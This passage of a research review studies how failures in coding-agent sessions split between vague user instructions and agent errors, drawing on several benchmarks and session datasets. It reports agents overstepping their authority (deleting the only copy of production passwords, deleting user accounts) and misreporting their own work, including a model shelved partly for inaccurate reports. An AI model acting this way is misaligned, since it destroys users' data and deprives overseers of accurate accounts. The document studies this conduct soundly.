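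IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done. OpenAI had more than one reason to shelve the model, so the decision does not show that overreach alone would have stopped the release. But the two faults make each other worse, because a user can often undo an unwanted change that the agent reports, and may not look for one that it leaves out.

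### Finding a requirement without acting on it

TiGanEval penalizes overreach only when it breaks one of the five requirements that the grader checks. An agent could add a feature that nobody wanted and still get full marks. The simulated user would not object either, because its complaints come from a prepared list of ways the requirements can fail.

In the server-settings task, the user tells the agent to leave a shared file alone, and the project does not let the agent edit it. The task also requires that deleting a set of declared settings remove only the records that belong to that set. These limits rule out particular mistakes, but they don't test whether an agent generally stays within its authority.

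Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a benchmark that does test this. It has 500 harmless tasks and scores actions outside the agent's authority separately from task completion. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of some production passwords. An agent that deletes everything removes the junk but also destroys the passwords.

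Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if it changes something or reads something sensitive, such as a private key, without the user's explicit or implicit authorization. By this definition, reading an ordinary log is never overeager, whatever the agent concludes from it. A grader can therefore separate working out a requirement from acting on it, at least when the evidence is not sensitive.

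In the payment example, the agent can read the request logs freely. It probably also has the authority to add a check for an existing charge to the new retry module, because the user asked for that module and would not want it to charge people twice. Even if the agent has correctly inferred that the shop owes customers refunds for earlier mistakes, it should report this and let the user decide whether to issue them.

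An agent can let the user decide and still finish its work. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several harnesses, and it overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Across the three models they tried in both harnesses, agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The OpenHands overreach rates exclude runs that timed out, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in overreach.

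The instruction affects overreach as well. On 76 tasks in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Removing the statement raised the overreach rate from 0–4% to 16–21%, depending on the model. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the effect fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for the one model they checked. A user can therefore reduce the risk by stating the limits, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a password file during a tidy-up should still be held responsible, even if the user didn't tell it to keep the file.

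A grader could give separate marks for finding a requirement and for handling it properly. The plan mode that Liu and colleagues tested comes close, since the agent had to investigate before it could edit anything. But execution began as soon as the agent had written its plan, without approval. If the user had to approve the plan first, a grader could check which requirements it contained, then penalize any later change outside it. Currently, an agent that discovers the double charges, reports them and waits for permission to change the code gets no credit in TiGanEval for the discovery.

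Approval has its own drawbacks. Planning first lowered the share of requirements met by more than 11 points for two of the three models, and some problems appear only once the agent has changed the code and run it. The user may also struggle to judge a requirement they had never thought of. The shop owner would find it easier to approve the extra check if the agent showed them a timed-out order from the log with a completed charge beside it.

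## What coding sessions show about who caused a failure

Benchmark designers choose which details to leave out, so their results cannot show how often real users leave out something that matters. Recorded sessions can, because they include what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the user reacted. But it is harder to tell from them who caused a failure, because nobody wrote down the true requirements in advance.

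### The users in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the main public dataset. A tool from the company Entire.io saves developers' conversations with coding agents alongside the resulting code, and the dataset collects these records from public GitHub projects whose developers chose to publish them. The first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from 205 projects, with more than 63,000 user messages. The September release has over three times as many sessions, from 707 projects. The users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

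GPT-5.4 sorted the users into types based on a summary of each session. "Expert nitpickers" make precise corrections while keeping the same goal, "vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway through. A fourth label, "other", covers sessions too short to judge.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type. In April they accounted for 47% of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. In the larger September release, the share was 36.7%. Mind changers were rarer, at 5% of vibe-coding sessions and 10% of other sessions in April, and 4.6% and 8.0% in September.

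*UserSWE* (2026) measures vagueness differently, by looking at how users opened 13,530 sessions in which the agent changed code. About 24% began with a general impression or a broad goal that named nothing specific in the code. In 94% of those, the user also gave no hint about the cause or the fix.

Judging by these figures, most users seem to know what they want and say so fairly clearly, but a user's type is poor evidence of who caused a failure. GPT-5.4's instructions tell it to choose "vague requester" when a user mostly sends short commands or confirmations, so someone who writes a thorough first message and then replies "yes" ten times could get that label. An "expert nitpicker" may later insist on details they left out of the first message. The labels are also unreliable, since two people sorting the same sessions agreed 79% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final decision 69%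 of the time.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. In April, 90% of sessions scored at least 50. In September, 87.5% did, and the average score was 73.2. Under the scoring guide, a session can score 50 to 69 even if it leaves a significant part of the work unfinished or has a known defect. The score also falls when the user has to repeat or correct things, so poor instructions and poor work can both lower it.

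Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions themselves. Most often, either the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent had done something unrelated to the request. Unrelated work is clearly the agent's fault, but an interrupted session could have failed for almost any reason.

### What users added later

Liu and colleagues, who built TiGanEval, had people read 100 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. In 56% of them, the first instruction was incomplete, meaning that an important requirement about the work's scope, implementation, checking or delivery appeared only later.

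This is more than twice the share of vague openings in UserSWE. The two samples differ, but a precise request can also be incomplete, like the one for a retry module.

Agents share some of the blame that the 56% figure seems to put on users. The annotators examined the requirements that users added later, ignoring replies such as "continue", and judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of them before the user mentioned them. In those cases the user left something out, but a more careful agent would have noticed the evidence for it and made the correction unnecessary. The agent could not have inferred the other 48%, though it might have learned some of them by asking. Claude Code, the most common agent in SWE-chat, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

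For the 52% figure, annotators counted a requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors that appeared only after the agent had started work. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents could have got half of these requirements right at the first attempt. Suppose the agent's first version crashes on an empty file, and the user then asks it to handle empty files. The crash made the requirement obvious, but perhaps nothing in the original project did. The agent is at fault for delivering that version without fixing the crash, but this is a lesser fault than ignoring a warning that was there from the start.

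Based on a random sample of 100 sessions, between about 46% and 65% of first instructions in SWE-chat are incomplete. The 52% is less certain because it counts requirements rather than sessions. Sessions averaged 17 user messages, and a few long ones could have supplied many of the requirements. Liu and colleagues also do not report how often their annotators agreed. The sample is large enough to show that incomplete instructions are common and that agents often miss usable evidence, but it does not show that users and agents are each half to blame.

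### Three meanings of a correction

Larger analyses of coding sessions usually look for moments when the user objects. In the September release of SWE-chat, users pushed back after roughly 46% of messages. Baumann and colleagues' "correction" category covers three different situations, so this figure is not an error rate for agents.

In the first case, the agent has made a mistake, such as changing the wrong file. In the second, the user supplies a missing fact, such as which type of request a web service expects. The agent may or may not have been able to look that up. In the third, the user has changed their mind, and the agent did what the user wanted at the time.

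All three get the same label. A small model, chosen partly for its low cost, assigned the labels. It chose the right category 67% of the time on a sample that people had checked. It was right 79% of the time when it only had to separate pushback from ordinary messages.

### What developers complained about in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of these objections. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported using another logging tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes of "misalignment", meaning breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or complained. It had to quote the conversation for every episode.

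The model's first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass by the same model discarded 46% of them. In some of the discarded episodes, the developer had never objected and the model had applied its own idea of good behaviour. In others, the model had claimed that the agent did not do something, but the log might not have recorded it. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

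The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit constraint (38.3% of episodes). It misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%, misreported its own work in 22.6%, wrote faulty code in 17.8%, misdiagnosed the technical situation in 11.6%, did more than the developer had asked in 10.2%, and ran a faulty command in 2.9%. An episode could have more than one label.

GPT-5.4 also assigned each episode one or two causes:

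| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Cause not clear from the log | 26.9% |
| Instruction was underspecified | 15.4% |
| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 9.5% |
| Agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% |
| Agent's usual habits overrode a stated preference | 2.4% |

An underspecified instruction contributed to 15.4% of all episodes, or 21% of those with an identified cause. The method cannot attribute a failure to the developer alone, so these figures don't show that developers cause a fifth of failures and agents cause the rest. GPT-5.4's instructions define misalignment as the agent failing to do what the developer asked or to infer what they meant. Even the "underspecified" label applies only if the agent filled the gap incorrectly. There is no label for a developer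 who changed their mind or misdiagnosed the bug, so such cases either drop out of the data or count against the agent.

The published examples show how debatable the cause of a failure can be. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. GPT-5.4 attributed the failure to an underspecified instruction, although the agent could have offered the choice between scrolling and separate pages in one sentence.

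In another session, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes deleted the existing user accounts. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted them again. GPT-5.4 classed this as failure to follow a clear instruction. That is fair for the second set of changes, which came after an extremely angry complaint, but the quoted evidence contains no earlier instruction to protect the accounts. The agent's first error was to miss an unstated requirement that any competent engineer would have recognised, which is worse than misreading a vague request but different from disobeying an instruction.

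People also found causes hard to judge. Two researchers labelling the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched their final answer on the cause 72% of the time and on the type of problem 84% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of what went wrong than of why. Testing a supposed cause would require running the task again with a clearer instruction.

### Failures that leave no complaint

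Developers will probably say something when an agent keeps ignoring a rule, but if they fix a small bug by hand, the conversation has no record of it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some problems look more common than others. For 90.7% of the episodes, they could not tell from the conversation whether the problem was ever resolved.

SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the user gave up and threw away all the code, because Entire.io's tool publishes a conversation only when the developer saves some of the resulting code. Baumann and colleagues say this probably makes agents look more successful than they are. It could also hide some of the worst instructions, if users who cannot explain what they want are more likely to give up.

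Complaints also leave out the vague requests that agents handled well. To estimate how risky vague instructions are, we need to know how many led to good work and how many led to trouble, but a count of episodes gives only the second number.

### Tracing a requirement from the user to the code

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by replacing real users with a language model. Its 75 tasks come from three existing coding benchmarks, so the full requirements are known. The simulated user, based on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers, opens with a short, vague request, inspects the agent's code after each revision, and raises one missing requirement at a time. The benchmarks' original tests then grade the finished work.

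GPT-5.5 reviewed 287 failed runs and gave each one any of five labels that applied:

| Label | What happened | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missing user requirement | The user never told the agent about it | About 12% |
| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | The agent misunderstood, or assumed something when it could have asked | About 14% |
| Forgotten requirement | The user stated it earlier and the agent never implemented it | About a third |
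| Technical bug | The agent understood it but wrote faulty code | About a third |
| Regression | The agent got it right, then broke it while adding something else | The remainder, roughly 7% |

These labels are a practical way to divide blame because they follow a requirement from the user to the finished code. A reviewer checks whether the user stated the requirement, then whether the agent understood it, and finally whether the agent built it and kept it working.

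In one case of a missing requirement, the simulated user asked for a function to check the web addresses of book covers, with an address and a list of allowed sites as inputs. The hidden tests also called it with the address alone, expecting it to use a built-in list that the user had never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues treat such failures as faults in the benchmark. If a real user had left out the same detail, a reviewer would also have to ask whether the agent could have found it in the project, which the label does not cover.

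A bad assumption can be partly the user's fault if their wording encouraged it. The other three labels, about three quarters of the total, point to the agent. In one run, for example, the user said the program should append one list to another when it had no key for merging them. The agent made that change, then undid it during later revisions.

The comparison with full instructions makes this division less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it received every requirement at the start and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. An agent that forgets a requirement has made a mistake, but it might not have made it if the user had given every requirement at the start. Both agents failed about half the tasks even with full instructions, so many of the technical bugs would probably have happened anyway. Raghavendra and colleagues did not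 report labels for those failures, so one cannot subtract them from the failures with the simulated user.

Agents given the same vague opening message also produced very different work. In one task, the user asked for a library catalogue to match imported authors by their ID numbers, add any new IDs to the existing record, and report an error if IDs conflicted. GPT-5.5's initial plan covered 96% of a checklist based on the full requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19%. Gemini's plan left out adding new IDs and handling conflicts, which the user had explicitly requested. GPT-5.5 had also written the checklist, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the plans. Both agents had the same message and the same project to read, so the gap between their plans came from the agents.

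The frequencies of the five labels come from sessions with a simulated user, which was instructed to withhold details at first and answer many questions with "your call". Real users might forget more requirements or give more of them at the start. The results also depend on which model plays the user. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. Raghavendra and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 inspected the code more often and gave the agent a more complete set of requirements by the end.

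## Measuring the user's share of the result

A session log shows what one agent did with one person's instructions, but not how the result would have changed with a better agent or better instructions. Researchers can test the effect of the agent by giving the same instructions to different agents, and the effect of the instructions by having different users do the same task with the same agent.

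### Swapping prompts between two image models

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) introduced the prompt swap with image generators, and other researchers have since run similar comparisons. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an AI. Each person wrote at least ten prompts and could earn a bonus for close matches. The experiment randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt first.

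Copying a picture suits this question because the true requirements are fixed and known in advance. The team scored each attempt using CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, by measuring how closely the attempt's list matched the target's. Identical pictures score 1. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with nearly the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

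The two groups therefore differed in both their model and their prompts. To separate these, Jahani and colleagues sent each group's prompts to both models. Call the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 the old prompts and those they wrote for DALL-E 3 the new ones, and let *Q*(model, prompts) be the average score for a combination. The total gain is then the sum of two parts:

model effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

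prompting effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

These are the four scores, measured from the starting point of DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0020 |
| **DALL-E 3** | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The model effect is 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The prompting effect makes up the rest, which Jahani and colleagues report as 0.0079, or 48%, after rounding. On these figures, a company that upgraded its model but kept its saved prompts would get about half of the available improvement.

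Random assignment made the two groups about equally skilled, so the prompting effect does not measure how skilled the people were. The DALL-E 3 group wrote better prompts for DALL-E 3 because they had seen the images it produced from their earlier ones. Some of the improvement that the formula attributes to the prompts should therefore arguably be attributed to the model.

Jahani and colleagues also offer a theory of why a better model should draw out better prompts. Suppose quality is 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort spent on the prompt, and each unit of effort costs *k*. The best amount of effort is then

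*x* = ln(*θs* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*θs*)

The paper concludes that people will put in more effort when the model improves. But the formula gives that result only when *k*, the penalty per unit of effort, is above about 37% of *θs*, and the paper assumes *k* is small. If *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.01, raising *θ* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 7.8 units to 5.5, because users need to help a better model less. The measured split does not depend on this theory, since it is calculated from only the four average scores.

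### Crediting the prompts first

The 51% figure comes from upgrading the model first and the prompts second. The opposite order gives a different answer, as it did with the invented success rates for vague and clear instructions. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts raised the score by only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.56). If we upgrade the prompts first, they account for 12% of the gain and the model for 88%, or the model accounts for all of it if we treat the 0.0020 as zero.

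Averaging the two orders attributes about 75% of the improvement to the model and 25% to the prompts if the new prompts' benefit on the old model is counted as zero, or 70% and 30% if the measured benefit of 0.0020 is used. This split is calculated here from the published scores; Jahani and colleagues do not report it. It is also imprecise, because a *p*-value of 0.56 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.005 to +0.009 for the new prompts' benefit on the old model. That range includes 0.0079, their benefit on the new model. If the two benefits were equal, the order would not matter and the prompts would account for almost half of the improvement.

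Jahani and colleagues think the benefit was small on DALL-E 2 because the model could not act on the extra detail. This is plausible. If they are right, the longer prompts would not be worth the effort for anyone still using DALL-E 2, and the value of a better prompt would depend on the model, as the loss from a missing detail did in coding tasks.

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning, which is unhelpful when someone is trying to copy a particular picture. Because the rewriting happened after the person had finished, it counts as part of execution. A grader who saw only the final image might wrongly blame the person's description for errors the rewriting introduced.

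The user's share also depends on the task. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 3,750 participants, people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, with no target to match. The model accounted for over 90% of the improvement and the prompts for about 7%. Automatic prompt rewriting helped slightly. Without a target, there are fewer exact requirements for the user to omit or the rewriter to distort.

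### When users ask for something different

In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) ran a two-way swap on prompts from everyday use of Midjourney, another image generator, before and after its upgrade from version 3 to version 4. Changes in the prompts accounted for 73% of the change in the images, changes in the AI for 20%, and the interaction between them for 7%. Because the interaction is so small, the order in which the two changes are counted hardly matters, and the prompts' share is between 73% and 80% either way.

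Lin's 73% is a share of how far the images moved, not of how much they improved, so it does not show that users played a much larger role in improving them than in the DALL-E experiment. GPT described each image in words, another model turned the description into numbers, and Lin calculated how far each change moved the result from the typical old image towards the typical new one. A user who switches from drawing dragons to mocking up product photographs can move the images a long way without improving them. Some of the new wording did take advantage of the upgrade. People used more terms such as "neon color" and "shutter speed", which version 4 understood better, and fewer such as "detailed", because it now added detail unprompted. The 73% combines these adjustments with any change in what people wanted to draw.

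In at least one switch between text models, rewriting the prompt brought almost no improvement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt that clearly beat the one tuned for Haiku. With some automatically rewritten prompts, the model made fewer errors on one set of questions because it declined to answer more often, but accuracy fell on another set. The original prompt had already been tuned for a stable task, so it probably had few gaps.

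Users can also respond to a better model by giving it harder work, which replaying old prompts will miss. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, illustrates this with an invented email assistant, which has these chances of writing a usable draft:

| | Routine email | Difficult email |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 90% | 30% |
| **New model** | 90% | 70% |

Everyone first asks for a routine email. The new model's usable drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to trust it with a more difficult, sensitive email. In the second round, eight in nine requests to the new model are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old model. The new model then succeeds 72.2% of the time and the old one 83.3%, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds of email.

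Li splits such a difference into a performance effect, which compares the models on the requests the old model received, and a composition effect, which comes from the change in requests. In the second round of the example, the performance effect is +4.4 points and the composition effect is −15.6, which together give the 11.1-point fall. The new model would therefore score lower than the old one in a live trial but higher in a replay of old requests.

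Li also derives a condition under which the two comparisons must agree on which model is better:

size of the performance effect ≥ share of requests that shift × gap between the new model's best and worst success rates

In the example, seven ninths of the requests shift and the gap is 20 points, so the right-hand side is 15.6. The performance effect of 4.4 is too small to guarantee agreement. A company can estimate all three quantities before releasing a model, although it has to guess the shift from earlier releases.

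The example is hypothetical, but it shows why pass rates from ordinary use are hard to compare. The pass rate can fall because people attempt harder tasks, even if neither the instructions nor the work has got worse. A model could also raise its average by steering people towards easy requests. Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the target picture, so their result cannot show how people would have used the new model if left to choose.

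### Solo ability and ability with an AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined whether some people are consistently better than others at getting good results from an AI, which a prompt swap does not show. They used the ChatBench dataset, in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with the help of one randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The analysis covers 396 questions and 11,008 answers.

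Counting correct answers would be unfair, because some people got harder questions. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together and places them on one scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

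A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Someone who gets six hard questions right can therefore earn a higher ability estimate than someone who gets eight easy ones right.

The usual version of the model gives each person a single ability. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two, one for working alone (*θ*) and one for working with the AI (*κ*), and let each question's difficulty differ between the two settings. The two-ability version was better than the single-ability version at predicting answers left out of the fitting. Each person gave only three answers alone, so the estimates are uncertain and the method pulls them towards the group average. It can therefore describe patterns across the 667 people but cannot reliably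 rank any two of them.

The correlation between solo ability and collaborative ability was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in collaborative ability that solo ability can predict, about 12%. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 and the predictable share was 41%. The larger correlation deserves more weight because these people's solo ability was easier to estimate. Even at the top of its margin of error, 0.79, solo ability leaves 38% of the variation unexplained, so being good with an AI does seem to be partly a separate skill.

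Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with Llama raised people's success rate by 16 percentage points and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. The margins of error for the two gains overlap. The 32-point gap between the models working alone shrank to about six points when each worked with people.

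Copying Llama's answers would have lowered most people's scores, so the 16-point gain must have come from something else, such as people rejecting its mistakes or questioning it until it produced something useful. People also improved on questions their AI could not solve alone. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older dataset in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse with the advice than others did without it. Conversation seems to have helped people recover from the AI's errors, although the two datasets also used different questions and systems.

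A one-unit advantage in solo ability raises a person's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% when working alone, but only to about 61% with an AI, because the AI partly makes up for lower ability. Collaborative skill that solo ability could not predict helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. This suggests that the skill also includes drawing out the AI's knowledge and trusting it at the right moments, since catching the AI's mistakes should help more on questions it tends to get wrong.

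Riedl and Weidmann propose that the skill rests on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. Language models rated users' messages for signs that the user was considering what the AI knew. Higher ratings were associated with better results when people worked with the AI, but had no clear relationship with their results when they worked alone. The explanation remains uncertain because the ratings were based on the prompts themselves, so a clear and complete prompt could earn a high rating and get a good answer even if the user had not reasoned about what the AI knew. The models' ratings also agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

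A more basic limit of the study as a measure of instruction quality is that a multiple-choice question already contains everything needed to answer it, and a user could paste the whole question into the chat. This leaves little or no specification gap, so *κ* reflects how well people question the AI and judge its answers at least as much as how well they explain a job. Each person also worked with only one model, so the data cannot show whether someone who is good with GPT-4o would be equally good with Llama. Both models date from 2024 and only chatted with users. Supervising an agent that spends an hour changing files may call for different skills.

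### Experienced users of current systems

Evidence from newer systems covers far more people, but researchers have less control over what those people do. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared users of its Claude chatbot, using conversations from one week in February. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic then compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as financial modelling for a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points, then rose to about 4 after further adjustment for model, type of use and country.

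Experienced users may have learned to write better instructions. Alternatively, they may have been different from the start, since early adopters are more likely to be technical, or they may be the satisfied users who stayed while others gave up. Anthropic discusses both alternatives, but its controls for task and country cannot rule them out. Following the same people from their first week would help, as long as the study also counted those who left. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, which could favour people who make their goals clear and say when they are satisfied.

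The closest evidence on agents is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it mishandles. Such a user knows the true requirements and can put more of them into the instruction.

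Sessions with users rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, and experts gained only a little more. A software background mattered less. When sessions produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

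Some of the difference between novices and other users may be circular, because Claude rated expertise from the finished transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly because Claude misunderstands something could therefore make the user look less knowledgeable. Experts also hit trouble less often, and when they did, they recovered to a verified success in 15% of cases, against 4% for novices. Better steering or the circular rating could equally explain this, and only an experiment that set users' knowledge in advance could separate the two.

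### The same task with a different user

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose expertise is set in advance. It combines two prompts, one describing the task and one describing the person. GPT-4.1 then plays either an expert, who gives clear and informative requests, or a non-expert, who needs more turns to complete the same task. Because the task description stays the same, any difference in results between the two users must come from their behaviour or from random variation between runs.

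A language model, again GPT-4.1, checks the agent's work against a list of subgoals. One score is the average share of subgoals that the agent completed across all its runs. A second, based on each task's best run, is the area under the curve of progress over the conversation, which is higher when the agent completes subgoals early. These are the results on the easier tasks from an airline customer-service benchmark:

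| Agent's model | Average progress, expert | Average progress, non-expert | Early progress, expert | Early progress, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 82% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 61% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 92% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87% | 49% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | 65% | 53% | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Replacing a non-expert user with an expert had effects ranging from a 38-point gain for Mistral Nemo to a 7-point loss for GPT-4o. Mistral Nemo ranked third of the six models with an expert and last with a non-expert. Most of this variation was not visible in the pass rates, because Chong and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 20 runs succeeded. Four of the six models scored 100% on that measure with both kinds of user.

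The table includes both users with both agents, so we can apply the averaged split again. Going from Mistral Nemo with a non-expert to GPT-4.1 with an expert raises progress from 49% to 95%, or 46 points. If we change the user first, the user accounts for 38 points and the agent for 8. If we change the agent first, the agent accounts for 33 points and the user for 13. Averaging the two orders gives 25.5 points to the user and 20.5 to the agent. As with the DALL-E split, this is our calculation from the published scores, not the researchers'.

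In the picture-copying experiment, better prompts seemed to help only with the better model. The interaction here runs the opposite way: the better agent depends less on a good user, and a good user makes up for much of the weaker agent's disadvantage. A picture's details exist only in the prompt, so a more capable image model can use more of them, whereas an airline agent can ask for the flight number or look up the booking. But this pair shows the pattern unusually clearly, and if GPT-4o replaced GPT-4.1, being an expert would make the user do worse. There were also only 21 airline tasks, and the easier ones are a subset of those.

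On 37 tasks from a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, GPT-4o mini had a higher pass rate than Mistral Nemo with an expert user (89% to 84%) but a lower one with a non-expert (84% to 92%). Chong and colleagues treat such reversals as evidence that evaluations should report the type of user. That is sensible advice, although these differences amount to only about two and three tasks, respectively.

Early progress was lower with the non-expert for every model, including on ToolSandbox. The lower scores don't necessarily reflect mistakes in execution, because even a perfect agent needs more turns when a user reveals information slowly. The measure can also penalize good habits. When a non-expert wanted to find an upcoming reminder, GPT-5 asked clarifying questions before using its tools, while Mistral Nemo used its tools first and asked afterwards. Both made the same final progress in the same number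 of turns, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 for early progress and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Acting first did no harm here because the agent was only searching reminders, but most users would prefer an agent that asked before cancelling a flight.

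## Rerunning a failed task with one thing changed

Comparing many users, or swapping prompts between models, gives an average, but a developer with a single failed run wants to know what went wrong in that run. They can read the transcript and name a cause, or try a counterfactual replay, running the task again with one factor changed to see whether the result changes.

### Naming a cause from the transcript

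*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each entry is labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest one counts.

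This definition describes an experiment, but instead of running it, three experts read the logs and judged which correction would have made each failed run succeed. This took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 were then tested on reproducing the labels. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

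*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) got better results by giving an LLM judge more evidence. The system turns tool descriptions, company policies and the run so far into specific checks, such as whether the number of T-shirts the agent reported matches the number the tool returned. The judge then sees every failed check. On 170 failed runs, it found the critical step, meaning the first failure from which the agent never recovered, in about 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of task. The 83% comes from incident-response runs with a median of three steps, so the judge had few steps to choose from.

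Human labelers can also disagree. In one run, the Who&When label marks an error that the system later recovered from by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues place the critical failure later, when the system invented a file location.

AgentRx also assigns each failure to one of nine categories, including underspecified user intent, meaning the agent lacked information it needed at that point. Human annotators chose this category for a third of the 39 failures from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The judge labelled none of these correctly, with or without the failed checks, although with the checks it recognised every case in which the agent had misread a tool's output. A missing detail often leaves no evidence in the transcript, whereas misreading an output creates a visible contradiction. Even a correct label would not have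 shown whether the request or the agent was at fault, because the agent could have asked the customer for the missing information.

### Why a label cannot identify a cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no label based only on a finished transcript can separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Suppose an agent skipped a test and then delivered faulty code. We can't say that skipping the test caused the failure without knowing what would have happened if the agent had run it, which the transcript doesn't show. Even if it had run the test, it might have ignored the result.

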